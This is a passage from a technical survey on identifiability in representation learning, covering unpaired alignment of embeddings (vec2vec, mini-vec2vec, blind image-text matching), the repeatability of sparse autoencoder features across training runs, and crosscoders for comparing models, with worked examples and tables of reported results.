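For linear mixtures, Timilsina, Shrestha and Fu (2024), in *Identifiable Shared Component Analysis of Unpaired Multimodal Mixtures*, work out when matching distributions is enough. Dataset $q$ contains

$$x^{(q)} = A^{(q)} \begin{pmatrix} c \\ p^{(q)} \end{pmatrix}, \qquad q = 1, 2,$$

where the shared factors $c$ have the same distribution in both datasets and $p^{(q)}$ contains the private ones. The method looks for two matrices, each with as many rows as there are shared factors, such that

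$$Q^{(1)} x^{(1)} \quad\text{and}\quad Q^{(2)} x^{(2)} \quad\text{have the same distribution,}$$

and the coordinates of each output are uncorrelated with unit variance. CCA would require the two outputs to agree pair by pair. Here, a separate network called a discriminator tries to tell which dataset an output came from, and training adjusts the matrices until it can only guess.

The outputs might contain private factors. For example, if the brightness of the photographs and the length of the texts had the same distribution, the method could return those two factors and match their distributions perfectly. The modality variability assumption rules this out. It requires, roughly, that projections containing private factors never have the same distribution in the two datasets. The assumption fails if all the factors are Gaussian, because every mixture of them is Gaussian too.

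Under this assumption, and if neither mixing matrix merges any factors, the outputs are $\Theta^{(1)} c$ and $\Theta^{(2)} c$ for two invertible matrices. Each dataset's shared factors are then block-identified, but one block may be rotated relative to the other, as in the square. To see when this can happen, let $M = (\Theta^{(1)})^{-1}\Theta^{(2)}$. Because the outputs match, $Mc$ has the same distribution as $c$, so $M$ is a symmetry of the shared factors. Timilsina and colleagues give two conditions, either of which limits $M$ to reordering, rescaling and flipping the factors:

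- The shared factors are independent and non-Gaussian, so the ICA theorem applies.
- The possible values of the shared factors fill a box, because the range of each factor does not depend on the others. A linear map that takes a box to itself can only reorder, rescale or flip its axes. The factors may otherwise depend on each other.

Both cases require that no two factors have the same distribution up to scale, and that no factor be distributed symmetrically around zero. Then $M = I$ is the only remaining possibility. These requirements are demanding, since an object's horizontal and vertical positions, for example, could easily have the same distribution.

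Timilsina and colleagues report that the basic method often struggled on real data, and they suspect that the data violated these conditions. They therefore add structure that makes the conditions on $c$ unnecessary. If both datasets have the same mixing matrix, a single $Q$ works for both, and no relative rotation can arise. Alternatively, a few paired samples can rule out a relative rotation. Each pair gives the equation $\Theta^{(1)}c = \Theta^{(2)}c$ for one value of $c$, so as many pairs as there are shared factors will generally force the two matrices to be equal. With 10 shared factors and 100 private ones in each dataset, this takes 10 pairs, while CCA needs 210. Modality variability is still necessary, because the method uses the unpaired data to separate the shared factors from the private ones.

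They tested the version that can use pairs on 1,874 human lung cancer cells, using RNA sequences and measurements of which stretches of DNA are accessible. Without any pairs, it was about three times as accurate at finding a cell's counterpart as an earlier autoencoder that used at least 256 pairs. With one pair, it was about five times as accurate, and accuracy kept rising as they added pairs, up to 256. This fits the theorem, though a multiple of the baseline doesn't show how many cells the method matched correctly.

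### When the number of shared factors is unknown

That method must be given the number of factors the datasets share. *Unpaired Multi-Domain Causal Representation Learning* (Sturma, Drton and colleagues, 2023) shows how to recover this number from the data, under stronger assumptions about the sources. The method runs ICA on each dataset separately and then looks for sources with the same distribution. Suppose ICA finds sources with skewness 2.0, 0.6 and −1.1 in the photographs, and −2.0, 0.6 and 1.5 in the texts. The first source in each list could match after a change of sign, and the second could match as it is. The third ones can't match with either sign, so they must be private. The method compares whole distributions, not just their skewness.

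The theorem assumes that all sources have different, asymmetric distributions, and that no dataset merges any of its own sources. The number of shared sources is then identifiable, and so are the mixing matrices, up to the order and signs of the sources. This also determines the joint distribution of the datasets, so one can predict the average text for a given photograph without any paired examples. Sturma and colleagues show that the requirement of different distributions is necessary in most cases. Symmetric sources are a smaller problem, because one can still tell that brightness, for example, is shared, though not whether bright photographs go with texts about day or night.

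With finite samples, two different sources may look alike. Sturma and colleagues compare them with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They prove that the probability of wrongly declaring a source shared falls exponentially with the number of datasets. In simulations with few samples, adding datasets also made the method miss more of the shared sources.

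*Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains* (Shrestha and Fu, 2024) proves a similar result for nonlinear mixtures without assuming that all the factors are independent. In its model, one function $g$ turns content $c$ and style $s$ into an image, and only the distribution of styles differs between collections. The collections could be handwritten and printed digits, for example, where the content is which digit it is. The content has to be independent of the style, and the styles have to differ enough that no mixture of content and style has the same distribution in every collection. Two collections can be enough, whereas earlier nonlinear results needed more than twice as many collections as style factors.

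Shrestha and Fu also let the encoder have more outputs than there are factors. The content outputs could then be constant while the style outputs store everything, since a constant has the same distribution in every collection and is independent of any style, and so satisfies both constraints. Shrestha and Fu prevent this by minimising the number of style outputs in use, which pushes the content out of them. Content and style are then both block-identified, and the researcher needs to know only upper limits on their dimensions. But the theorem requires the same $g$ for all collections, so it doesn't apply to photographs and texts, or to two networks with unrelated coordinates.

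### vec2vec

Unpaired alignment works surprisingly well on the embeddings of large text models, although none of these theorems was designed for them. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec, which translates one text encoder's embeddings into another's. Jha, Zhang and colleagues propose a stronger version of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, in which text encoders converge so closely that one can learn the translation without pairs.

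An input adapter for each encoder, $A_1$ or $A_2$, maps its embeddings into a common space. A network $T$, which both encoders use, processes the result, and an output adapter, $B_1$ or $B_2$, maps it into one of the original spaces. All parts are small neural networks, so the translations can be nonlinear:

$$F_1 = B_2 \circ T \circ A_1, \qquad F_2 = B_1 \circ T \circ A_2.$$

Training combines four kinds of loss:

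1. The adversarial losses use discriminators to make translated embeddings indistinguishable from real ones, and to make the two encoders' vectors indistinguishable in the common space.
2. The reconstruction loss requires $B_1 \circ T \circ A_1$ to return the first encoder's embeddings unchanged, and likewise for the second.
3. The cycle loss requires a translation there and back, $F_2(F_1(x))$, to end at $x$.
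4. The last loss compares dot products between embeddings, to keep the similarities among translated texts consistent with the target space.

In the square with equal weights, a wrong map can minimize all four losses. If $F_1$ rotates the square by 90° and $F_2$ rotates it back, the distributions match, every round trip returns to its starting point, and all dot products stay the same. So vec2vec can work only if the distributions of real embeddings are asymmetric enough to rule out such maps.

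Jha and colleagues trained each translator on a million short texts per encoder from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries and answers from Wikipedia. The two encoders had no texts in common. The researchers tested each translator by translating an embedding and finding the nearest of 8,192 true embeddings in the target space. The nearest one belonged to the right text 99% of the time for translations from the encoder Granite to the encoder GTR. Optimal transport, which matches the points of two clouds to minimize the total mismatch, had a top-1 accuracy of 0.00, even though its inputs were embeddings of the same texts in both spaces.

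Three of the five main encoders (GTE, E5 and Stella) build on the same language model, BERT. For pairs of these encoders, leaving the embeddings unchanged gives an accuracy of 0.99 or 1.00, so these pairs are a weak test of vec2vec. For the 14 ordered pairs with different underlying models, vec2vec's accuracy ranged from 0.82 to 1.00.

Training is unstable, however. Jha and colleagues ran 15 random seeds for a related pair of encoders and 15 for an unrelated pair, each for ten passes through the data. Accuracy reached 80% in 14 of the runs with related encoders but in only three of those with unrelated encoders. The published results come from the best of several initialisations. Removing any one of the cycle loss, the dot-product loss or the discriminators in the common space lowered GTE-to-GTR accuracy from 0.91 to 0.00. But if most runs with every component also fail, a single failed run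 without one component is weak evidence that the component is necessary.

Both clouds came from the same collection of texts, which guarantees the equal proportions that distribution matching needs. After training, the translators also worked on other kinds of text, but less reliably. For unrelated encoders, accuracy ranged from 0.53 to 1.00 on tweets, in a gallery of 800, and from 0.01 to 0.60 on medical records, in a gallery of 8,192. Jha and colleagues warn that an intruder with a stolen database of embeddings could translate them and infer the documents' contents. But the intruder might have only the stolen embeddings to train on, and the mix of topics in those documents could differ from that in any text the intruder can collect.

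### A linear alternative

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaces adversarial training with a short series of standard steps:

1. Centre each cloud and scale every embedding to length 1.
2. Divide each cloud into 20 clusters. Match the cluster centres between the clouds so that their pairwise similarities agree as well as possible.
3. Describe each embedding by its cosines with the 20 matched centres, as in relative representations. Repeat the clustering and matching 30 times and join the lists, which gives 600 cosines per embedding.
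4. Pair each embedding in the first cloud with the average of the 50 embeddings in the second cloud that have the most similar lists. Fit a rotation to these artificial pairs.
5. Apply the rotation, find new neighbours in the target space, and refit. Repeat this many times, averaging the new map with the old one, and finish with a correction based on 500 clusters.

This uses about 26,000 sentences per encoder and takes less than ten minutes on a CPU, compared with one to seven days on a GPU for most vec2vec models. The table compares top-1 accuracy for some unrelated encoders, again with 8,192 candidates.

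| From, to | Optimal transport | vec2vec | mini-vec2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite, GTR | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| GTE, GTR | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| GTR, E5 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| E5, GTR | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Stella, GTR | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Across all 20 ordered pairs, accuracy was between 0.96 and 1.00, and three runs per pair gave almost identical results. GTE and GTR were the exception, because the method often converged to a worse solution for them with 20 clusters. Dar therefore used 30, which made failures rarer. Even the failed runs had an accuracy of about 90%.

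These results are better evidence of common structure than a map fitted on pairs would be. The procedure uses no true pairs, so it can't have memorised any, and a nearly rigid map can change the texts' relative positions only slightly. But the spaces aren't identical, since the average cosine between a mapped embedding and the true one was only 0.49 to 0.71 after centring. This is enough to find the right text among 8,192, because two random directions in 768 dimensions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, but finding it among millions would be harder.

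### Matching images with words

Image and text embeddings share less structure than embeddings from two text encoders do, so Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, match whole classes instead of single items. They average each class's image embeddings and text embeddings separately, then compute the similarities between classes within each modality. Then they look for the assignment of image classes to text classes that makes the two sets of similarities agree best. This is a quadratic assignment problem, like the one mini-vec2vec solves for its cluster centres.

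For example, suppose the vision model gives cat and dog a similarity of 0.8, cat and aeroplane 0.2, and dog and aeroplane 0.1, while the language model gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0.15. We can score an assignment by multiplying the similarities it pairs up and adding the products. The correct assignment scores $0.56 + 0.06 + 0.015 = 0.635$. Swapping cat and dog scores 0.62, and the other four assignments score at most 0.395. The aeroplane is therefore easy to match, but a little noise in the similarities could cause cat and dog to be swapped.

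The number of possible assignments grows from 3.6 million for 10 classes to about $2.7 \times 10^{32}$ for 30. A commercial solver failed even on problems with fewer than 30 classes. Schnaus and colleagues adapted an existing algorithm that also bounds the best possible score, so it can sometimes prove that its solution is optimal. For 100 classes, their version stores on the order of a million numbers instead of 100 million.

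They tested 33 vision models and 27 language models on four datasets, and found better-than-chance matches for many sets of classes. Accuracy varied greatly with the choice of classes, and they developed a way to select sets likely to match well. Their results show that blind matching of images and text is possible in favourable cases. These results fall far short of those for text encoders, where the right answer was one of 8,192 single texts.

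Proving that an assignment is optimal doesn't guarantee that it's correct either. If the scores for the cat and the dog had been reversed, the optimal assignment would have been wrong, and a better solver would only have found it more reliably.

### How to check an unpaired alignment

The most direct way to check an alignment is to test it on a few held-out pairs. With 20 pairs and a gallery of 8,192, random guessing would get two or more right only about three times in a million, so two correct matches rule out a complete failure. But the map could still swap two clusters. If those clusters make up 5% of the inputs, 20 random pairs will miss the error 36% of the time, and it takes about 60 to bring this below 5%. Choosing pairs from different clusters, especially clusters that resemble each other, is more efficient.

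Paired samples can also be used to choose between candidate maps. In the square with equal weights, one paired dog sample rules out every map except the correct one and one diagonal reflection. Adding a paired cat sample rules out the reflection, but adding a paired boat sample would not, because the reflection keeps the boats in place.

Comparing restarts requires no paired samples. Researchers can run the method with several seeds, keep the runs with the lowest losses, and count how often these runs map the same input to the same nearest neighbour. If equally good runs disagree, the distributions don't determine the map. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the runs may find the same wrong map, as they would if cats were more common than dogs in the texts but less common in the photographs.

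Researchers can search for symmetries by aligning a network with itself. They split its embeddings into two halves with no inputs in common, apply a random rotation to one half, and run the alignment method. Because they know the correct map, they can measure accuracy on every input. If a wrong map matches the distributions almost as well as the correct one, the embeddings have a near-symmetry, and the same error is likely to occur between networks. For methods that match clusters, researchers can also swap two matched clusters and measure how much the score falls.

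Finally, the researcher can remove half of one large cluster from one of the clouds and refit the map. If the map changes, the alignment depends on both collections covering their topics in the same proportions, and the researcher needs a reason to believe they do.

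## Checking whether sparse features are repeatable within one network

Suppose a researcher extracts sparse features from two language models and finds a close match for 35% of them. If two extractions from the same model, with different random seeds, match for only 42%, then most of the mismatch between the models comes from variation between extractions, and the 35% doesn't measure how many features the models have in common. Researchers therefore need to measure the match rate within one network before they compare networks, whether they match separate sets of features or train a crosscoder, which learns one set for several models together.

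### Dictionaries and codes

A sparse autoencoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a code $z$ and then tries to rebuild $x$ from the code:

$$z = \sigma\big(W(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + b'.$$

Each column of the dictionary $D$ is a direction in activation space, usually scaled to length 1, that corresponds to one feature. The code lists how strongly each feature is active, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of its entries to zero. In a TopK autoencoder, $\sigma$ keeps the $k$ largest entries. An older design uses ReLU, which zeroes negative values, and penalises the sum of the activations (an L1 penalty). Training minimises the reconstruction error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$.

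Dictionaries usually have far more directions than the activations have coordinates, for example 16,384 directions for 768 coordinates. This allows for superposition, in which a network stores features in overlapping directions. Superposition works as long as only a few features are active at a time. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give the example of a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon, which involves tennis, two players and an event in England, but not thousands of other things.

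### When a code is unique

A classical result is that, for a fixed dictionary $D$, codes with at most $m$ active features are unique if every set of $2m$ dictionary directions is linearly independent. If two different codes $z$ and $z'$ of this kind gave the same vector, then $D(z - z')$ would be zero. Since $z - z'$ would have between 1 and $2m$ nonzero entries, some set of $2m$ directions would be linearly dependent.

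The directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ satisfy the condition for $m = 1$, because any two of them are linearly independent. They violate it for $m = 2$, because a plane cannot contain four linearly independent directions. The point $(2, 1)$, for example, has three codes, each with two active features.

| Active features | Code | Sum of absolute activations |
|---|---|---|
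| 1 and 2 | (2, 1, 0) | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | (1, 0, 1.41) | 2.41 |
| 2 and 3 | (0, −1, 2.83) | 3.83 |

Requiring non-negative activations removes only the last code. An L1 penalty would select the second, while the TopK rule allows either of the first two. This may be one reason L1 autoencoders are often more repeatable. Nobody can check the condition directly for real dictionaries, because one with 4,096 features and 40 active has about $10^{170}$ sets of 80 directions.

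The dictionary is also unknown. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) adapts a theorem by Hillar and Sommer that covers this case. If the data include a suitable collection of sparse codes, any two dictionaries that satisfy the condition and reproduce the data exactly are the same up to order and scale. The theorem's collection is large, with 940,800 codes for 16 features with three active.

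Song and colleagues argue that TopK training pushes towards these conditions. They prove that a dictionary satisfies the independence condition if the encoder recovers every sparse code from the vector that the code produces. But this premise can't hold exactly with the encoder in their proof, which takes the inner product of the vector with every direction and keeps the $k$ largest. If only one feature is active and $k$ is at least 2, this encoder also returns a second feature, unless the active feature's direction is perpendicular to all the others. The directions can't all be perpendicular to each other in a dictionary with more directions than dimensions. Whether TopK features are repeatable therefore has to be tested empirically.

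### Two studies with different answers

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK autoencoders on the same data in the same order, so only the initial weights differed. They used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the features of two runs, once by encoder directions and once by decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7. The table compares their main experiment with that of Song and colleagues.

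| | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Pythia-160M | Pythia-160M |
| Activations | output of the sixth feed-forward block | residual stream (the running sum of all blocks' outputs) at layer 8 |
| Dictionary size | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Training tokens | 8 billion | 500 million |
| Score | share of features that count as shared | mean absolute cosine of matched decoder directions |
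| Result for TopK | 42% | 0.80 |

Paulo and Belrose found that two runs on Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 features, shared only 30% of them. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many unshared features still looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting where the feature was active, but the feature's cosine similarity with its match in the other run was only 0.10. A convincing description is therefore not evidence that a feature will appear in another run.

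The studies disagree partly because they use different scores. For example, four features with cosines of 0.95, 0.90, 0.69 and 0.66 have a mean of 0.80, but only half pass a threshold of 0.7. The scores can't explain all of the disagreement, because the overall average in Paulo and Belrose's runs was also below 0.80. The average similarity was 0.72 for features with the same partner in both matchings and 0.33 for the rest.

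Paulo and Belrose also found that larger dictionaries overlap less, and theirs had twice as many features. Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest consistency over three runs, so 0.80 is closer to a best case than to a typical result. However, longer training increases the overlap, and Paulo and Belrose used 16 times as many tokens, which should have raised theirs.

The right dictionary size is unknown for real networks, but Song and colleagues could vary the size in simulations. When they gave the autoencoder 160 features to learn 80 true ones, the learned features matched the true ones with a mean cosine of 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. The runs may match less well because several learned features can represent the same true one, and each run may learn different ones. The 0.95 is also higher because it includes only the 80 best matches. With 80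 features for 800 true ones, the mean cosine fell to 0.75 with the true features and 0.60 between runs.

Common features are more repeatable than rare ones. In Song's runs on Pythia, the mean cosine was 0.51 for features active at most 2.4 times per million tokens and 0.96 for the 33 most frequent features. Peng and colleagues derive such a pattern by assuming that a fixed set of true features exists. They prove that a dictionary too small to hold all these features should recover the most common ones first, if its sparsity is right and no feature always occurs with another.

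In tests on two text-embedding models, about 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 directions had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each of five larger dictionaries, the largest with 131,072. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal components. These results weaken the case that sparse features are arbitrary, but the embeddings tested represent whole texts and may be easier to decompose than activations at single tokens.

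### Features that return in almost every run

An average over features doesn't show which ones a researcher can rely on. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature has a match in another run, meaning a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They call a feature stable if it has a match in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it has one in at most 5%. They then compared several autoencoder designs, each with 16,384 features. JumpReLU, one of the designs in the table, learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

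| Design | Average number of active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The L1 design was the most repeatable but reconstructed the activations worst. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with L1, whereas Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent. One likely reason for the disagreement is that many features in Song's L1 autoencoder were almost never active, which lowered its average consistency. Gerasimov and colleagues added a loss to revive such features.

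The unstable share fell with more training but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Removing the unstable features did less damage to reconstruction and next-token prediction than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features also responded more often to word fragments and punctuation.

Gerasimov and colleagues think that many unstable features are different choices of axes within the same subspace. In a simulation, they placed 20 of 100 true features in a common plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while these 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The autoencoders still found the plane, so in the terms used for shared factors, the 20 features were recoverable as a block but not individually.

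On GPT-2, the leading directions of one run's unstable features also explained the unstable features of other runs well. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the unstable features effectively occupied about 60% of the dimensions, and a random subspace of that size captures about 60% of the squared length of an average direction.

A control with random weights gives clearer evidence that feature stability is meaningful. When the researchers trained autoencoders on an untrained GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, even though automatic descriptions of the features could still score well.

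### The same dictionary with different codes

All these studies match directions, but researchers who use sparse features usually look at which ones are active on an input. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) show in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that a repeatable dictionary doesn't guarantee repeatable codes, which record those activations. They define a sparse autoencoder as statistically identifiable when both the dictionary and the codes agree, up to the order and signs of the features.

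Their impossibility theorem states that, for some dictionaries, every encoder has an alternative with equally good reconstructions but different active features. For example, suppose two runs learn exactly the three directions above, so their dictionaries have a cosine of 1. For the point $(2, 1)$, one encoder may return the code $(2, 1, 0)$ and the other $(1, 0, 1.41)$. Both reconstruct the point perfectly, but only one of the three features is active in both codes.

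All the directions of the dictionary in the proof lie in a $k$-dimensional subspace, so no autoencoder that reconstructs varied activations would learn it. The theorem therefore shows that stable dictionaries can have unstable codes, but not how often this happens in practice.

To rule the problem out, one can require that $D$ roughly preserve the length of sparse codes:

$$(1 - \delta)\lVert z \rVert^2 \;\le\; \lVert Dz \rVert^2 \;\le\; (1 + \delta)\lVert z \rVert^2.$$

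This is the restricted isometry property. The classical version covers every combination of $k$ features, which is too many to check. Nelson and colleagues impose it only on combinations that occur. They take the codes of two random inputs, pool their active features, and require the inequality to hold for every code that uses only the pooled features. In the example, $(2, 1, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 1.41)$ together use all three features. The inequality must therefore hold for the code $(1, 1, -\sqrt{2})$, which gives the zero vector, so no $\delta$ below 1 satisfies it.

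They prove that two autoencoders that satisfy the weaker condition have nearly the same dictionaries and codes, with differences that vanish as the reconstruction error goes to zero. The theorem also assumes that the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations and strengths. (They replaced their original assumption about strengths after finding it too weak while formalising the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.) The guarantee covers only the distribution of the training data and doesn't imply that the features are the true ones.

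### Three changes to the design

Nelson and colleagues made three changes to the TopK autoencoder:

1. Signed features. The encoder keeps the $k$ entries with the largest absolute values, so one feature can be negative. An ordinary TopK autoencoder needs two opposite directions for this.
2. An isometry penalty. It measures how far the feature directions are from perpendicular, using the $2k$ features that respond most strongly to an input.
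3. A multistep encoder. It revises the code five times instead of computing it in one step.

They trained several copies of each design with 4,096 features and matched the dictionaries of each pair. Code overlap in the table is the number of features active in both codes divided by the number active in either.

| Activations | Design | Reconstruction error | Dictionary cosine | Code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
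| Simulated | TopK | 0.447 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| | Signed | 0.318 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| | Signed, penalty | 0.318 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| | All three changes | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| | Signed | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| | Signed, penalty | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| | All three changes | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| DINOv2 (images) | TopK | 0.217 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| | Signed | 0.235 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
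| | Signed, penalty | 0.237 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| | All three changes | 0.191 | 0.81 | 0.36 |

With 40 active features per token, an overlap of 0.40 means that two runs share about 23 of them, and an overlap of 0.63 means they share about 31. So almost half of the features active on a given token differ between runs of a standard autoencoder on Pythia, even though its dictionary cosine is above 0.8.

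The simulated gains are very large, but the simulated codes included both positive and negative values, which favours signed features. On real activations, signed features alone worked best for Pythia, and adding the penalty worked best for DINOv2. In both cases, the multistep encoder gave the lowest reconstruction error but the least repeatable codes, and Nelson and colleagues suspect this is because training gets stuck in different solutions. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes a similar point in its title, that functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

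### Learning features in a fixed order

In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) try to remove the ambiguity in feature order. They train an autoencoder to reconstruct the activations from the first feature alone, from the first two, and so on, which pushes the most useful features to the front. Matryoshka autoencoders, an earlier design, do this for only a few group sizes.

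Wang and colleagues state a theorem that this loss recovers the true features in order of frequency if the true dictionary satisfies the independence condition and activations are non-negative. The proof seems to need a further assumption, because the loss also depends on how strong the activations are. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions, and one is active on half of the inputs with strength 1 while the other is active on a tenth with strength 10. Their mean squared activations are 0.5 and 10, so putting the rarer feature first gives a lower loss.

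In a simulation with 100 true features, ordering the features raised the mean cosine between runs from 0.57 to 0.66 and the cosine with the true features from 0.48 to 0.81. On Gemma-2-2B, the order was more consistent than with Matryoshka autoencoders and the early features were more repeatable, but average repeatability over all 4,096 features was lower. Matching features between runs already removes differences in order, so the method improves repeatability only where it also makes the directions more stable.

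### Measuring dictionaries and codes separately

1. Train at least five autoencoders on the same activations with different seeds. Keep the design, dictionary size, sparsity and number of tokens fixed, and record the reconstruction error and the number of features that are never active. To learn whether the data order matters too, vary it in a separate set of runs.

2. Match the dictionaries of each pair of runs with the Hungarian algorithm. Report the mean cosine, the share of features above 0.7, and both figures for rare and common features separately. For signed features, use absolute cosines and record which features need a sign flip.

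3. Run both encoders on the same new inputs and reorder the codes with the matching from step 2. Report the overlap of the active features, and the distance between the codes divided by their average length. For the codes $(2, 1, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 1.41)$, the overlap is 1/3 and the distance is $2/1.98 = 1.01$, although the dictionaries are identical.

4. Estimate the chance level for code overlap by shuffling the inputs of one run. Two random sets of 40 features out of 4,096 have an overlap of about 0.005, but features that are active on most inputs can raise this considerably. As a control for the whole procedure, repeat it on a copy of the network with random weights.

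5. If the dictionaries agree but the codes don't, find new codes for both dictionaries with orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard algorithm that adds one feature at a time. In Nelson's simulations with signed features, this raised the overlap from 0.49 to 0.91, so the encoder was the weak point. On Pythia it lowered the overlap from 0.63 to 0.40, so replacing the encoder would not have helped.

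6. Count how often each feature returns, and use the features that return in every run to compare networks. With five runs, a feature that has a 50% chance of returning passes this test 6% of the time. With ten runs, it passes only 0.2% of the time. If a group of features fails individually, check whether their subspace returns more reliably than a random subspace of the same size, in which case the group can still be compared as a block.

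## Learning one set of sparse features for several models

Two dictionaries trained on different models have no common numbering, so feature 500 in one has no particular relation to feature 500 in the other. Researchers can match the features afterwards or train a single dictionary for all the models.

If the dictionaries are trained separately, neither has access to the other model, so training can't have produced the agreement between them. But variation between training runs lowers every match. Ognev and colleagues measured both effects on four language models with one to two billion parameters (Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3). They paired each feature with the one in another model whose activations on the same text correlated most with its own. The median correlation was 0.43 to 0.45, depending on the sample. For two dictionaries trained on the same model with different seeds, it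 was 0.77. Much of the shortfall from a perfect correlation between models may therefore come from the dictionaries.

### One code, several decoders

A crosscoder, a design that Jack Lindsey and co-authors introduced in 2024, makes matching unnecessary. It reads the activations $x_A$ and $x_B$ of two models on the same token, computes one sparse code $f$ from both, and reconstructs each model's activations with that model's own decoder:

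$$f = \sigma\big(W_A x_A + W_B x_B + b\big), \qquad \hat{x}_m = D_m f + b_m \quad (m = A, B).$$

Each feature $i$ has one activation $f_i$ per token but a separate direction $d_i^m$ in each model. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, use crosscoders to compare stages of a language model's training. Their version has a ReLU for $\sigma$ and a sparsity penalty on the decoder lengths. With a general penalty weight $\lambda$, the loss is

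$$\sum_m \lVert x_m - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_m \lVert d_i^m \rVert.$$

The relative decoder norm then labels each feature:

$$R_i^A = \frac{\lVert d_i^A \rVert}{\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert}.$$

A value near 1 means that the feature belongs to model A, near 0 that it belongs to model B, and near 0.5 that they share it. The score also depends on the scale of each model's activations, so researchers need to bring them to a common scale first. Otherwise, if all of B's activations are ten times as large as A's, an equally shared feature has lengths 1 in A and 10 in B and a score of 0.09.

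### Shared features that look specific

The sparsity penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model. Suppose a feature has activation 1, its true lengths are 1 in model A and 0.2 in model B, and $\lambda = 0.4$. For a true length $t$, training chooses the length $\ell$ that minimises

$$(t - \ell)^2 + 0.4\,\ell.$$

The minimum is at $\ell = t - 0.2$, or at 0 if that would be negative.

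| | Length in A | Length in B | Relative decoder norm for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| True feature | 1 | 0.2 | 0.83 |
| Fitted feature | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |

The penalty subtracts the same amount from both lengths, which reduces the shorter one to zero. The feature then looks exclusive to A, although B has it too.

The penalty also doesn't discourage a crosscoder from splitting one shared concept into two features that each look specific to one model. One shared feature with length 0.8 in both models adds $0.4 \times (0.8 + 0.8)$ to the penalty. Two features with the same activations, one for each model, add $0.4 \times 0.8$ each, for the same total. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, cite both shrinkage and this decoupling as reasons to avoid the penalty.

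BatchTopK replaces the penalty with a limit on the number of active features. Over a batch of tokens, it keeps the features with the largest values of $f_i(\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert)$, on average $k$ per token, and sets the rest to zero. Only the reconstruction error then determines the lengths, so the best-fitting lengths in the example are 1 and 0.2. The limit also discourages splitting a concept into two features, because they would use two of the $k$ places.

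### Making room for real differences

Limiting the number of active features favours those shared between models. Suppose only one more feature can be active on a token. A shared feature with length 1 in both models would reduce the total squared error by $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$, while a feature with length 1.2 in model A alone would reduce it by only $1.2^2 = 1.44$. The shared feature is therefore chosen, although the other would reduce A's error more. Three designs are meant to correct this bias.

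| Design | Change |
|---|---|
| Designated shared features | Some features have the same direction in both models and a lower penalty or a larger activation budget, so that they absorb what is common. |
| Dedicated Feature Crosscoder | Each model has its own group of features, which cannot contribute to the other model's reconstruction. A third group serves both. |
| Delta-Crosscoder | An extra loss makes the non-shared features predict the difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version. |

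*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) introduced the dedicated design. In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one of two models, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary was too small for all the concepts. But it usually also produced more false positives, including shared concepts that ended up in one model's group. Every feature in such a group has a relative decoder norm of exactly 0 or 1 by construction, so the norm can't be used to check whether the feature is really exclusive.

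Delta-Crosscoder targets narrow fine-tuning, which changes a model's activations only slightly. Its extra loss is

$$\big\lVert (x_{\mathrm{ft}} - x_{\mathrm{base}}) - (D_{\mathrm{ft}} - D_{\mathrm{base}})\, z_\Delta \big\rVert^2,$$

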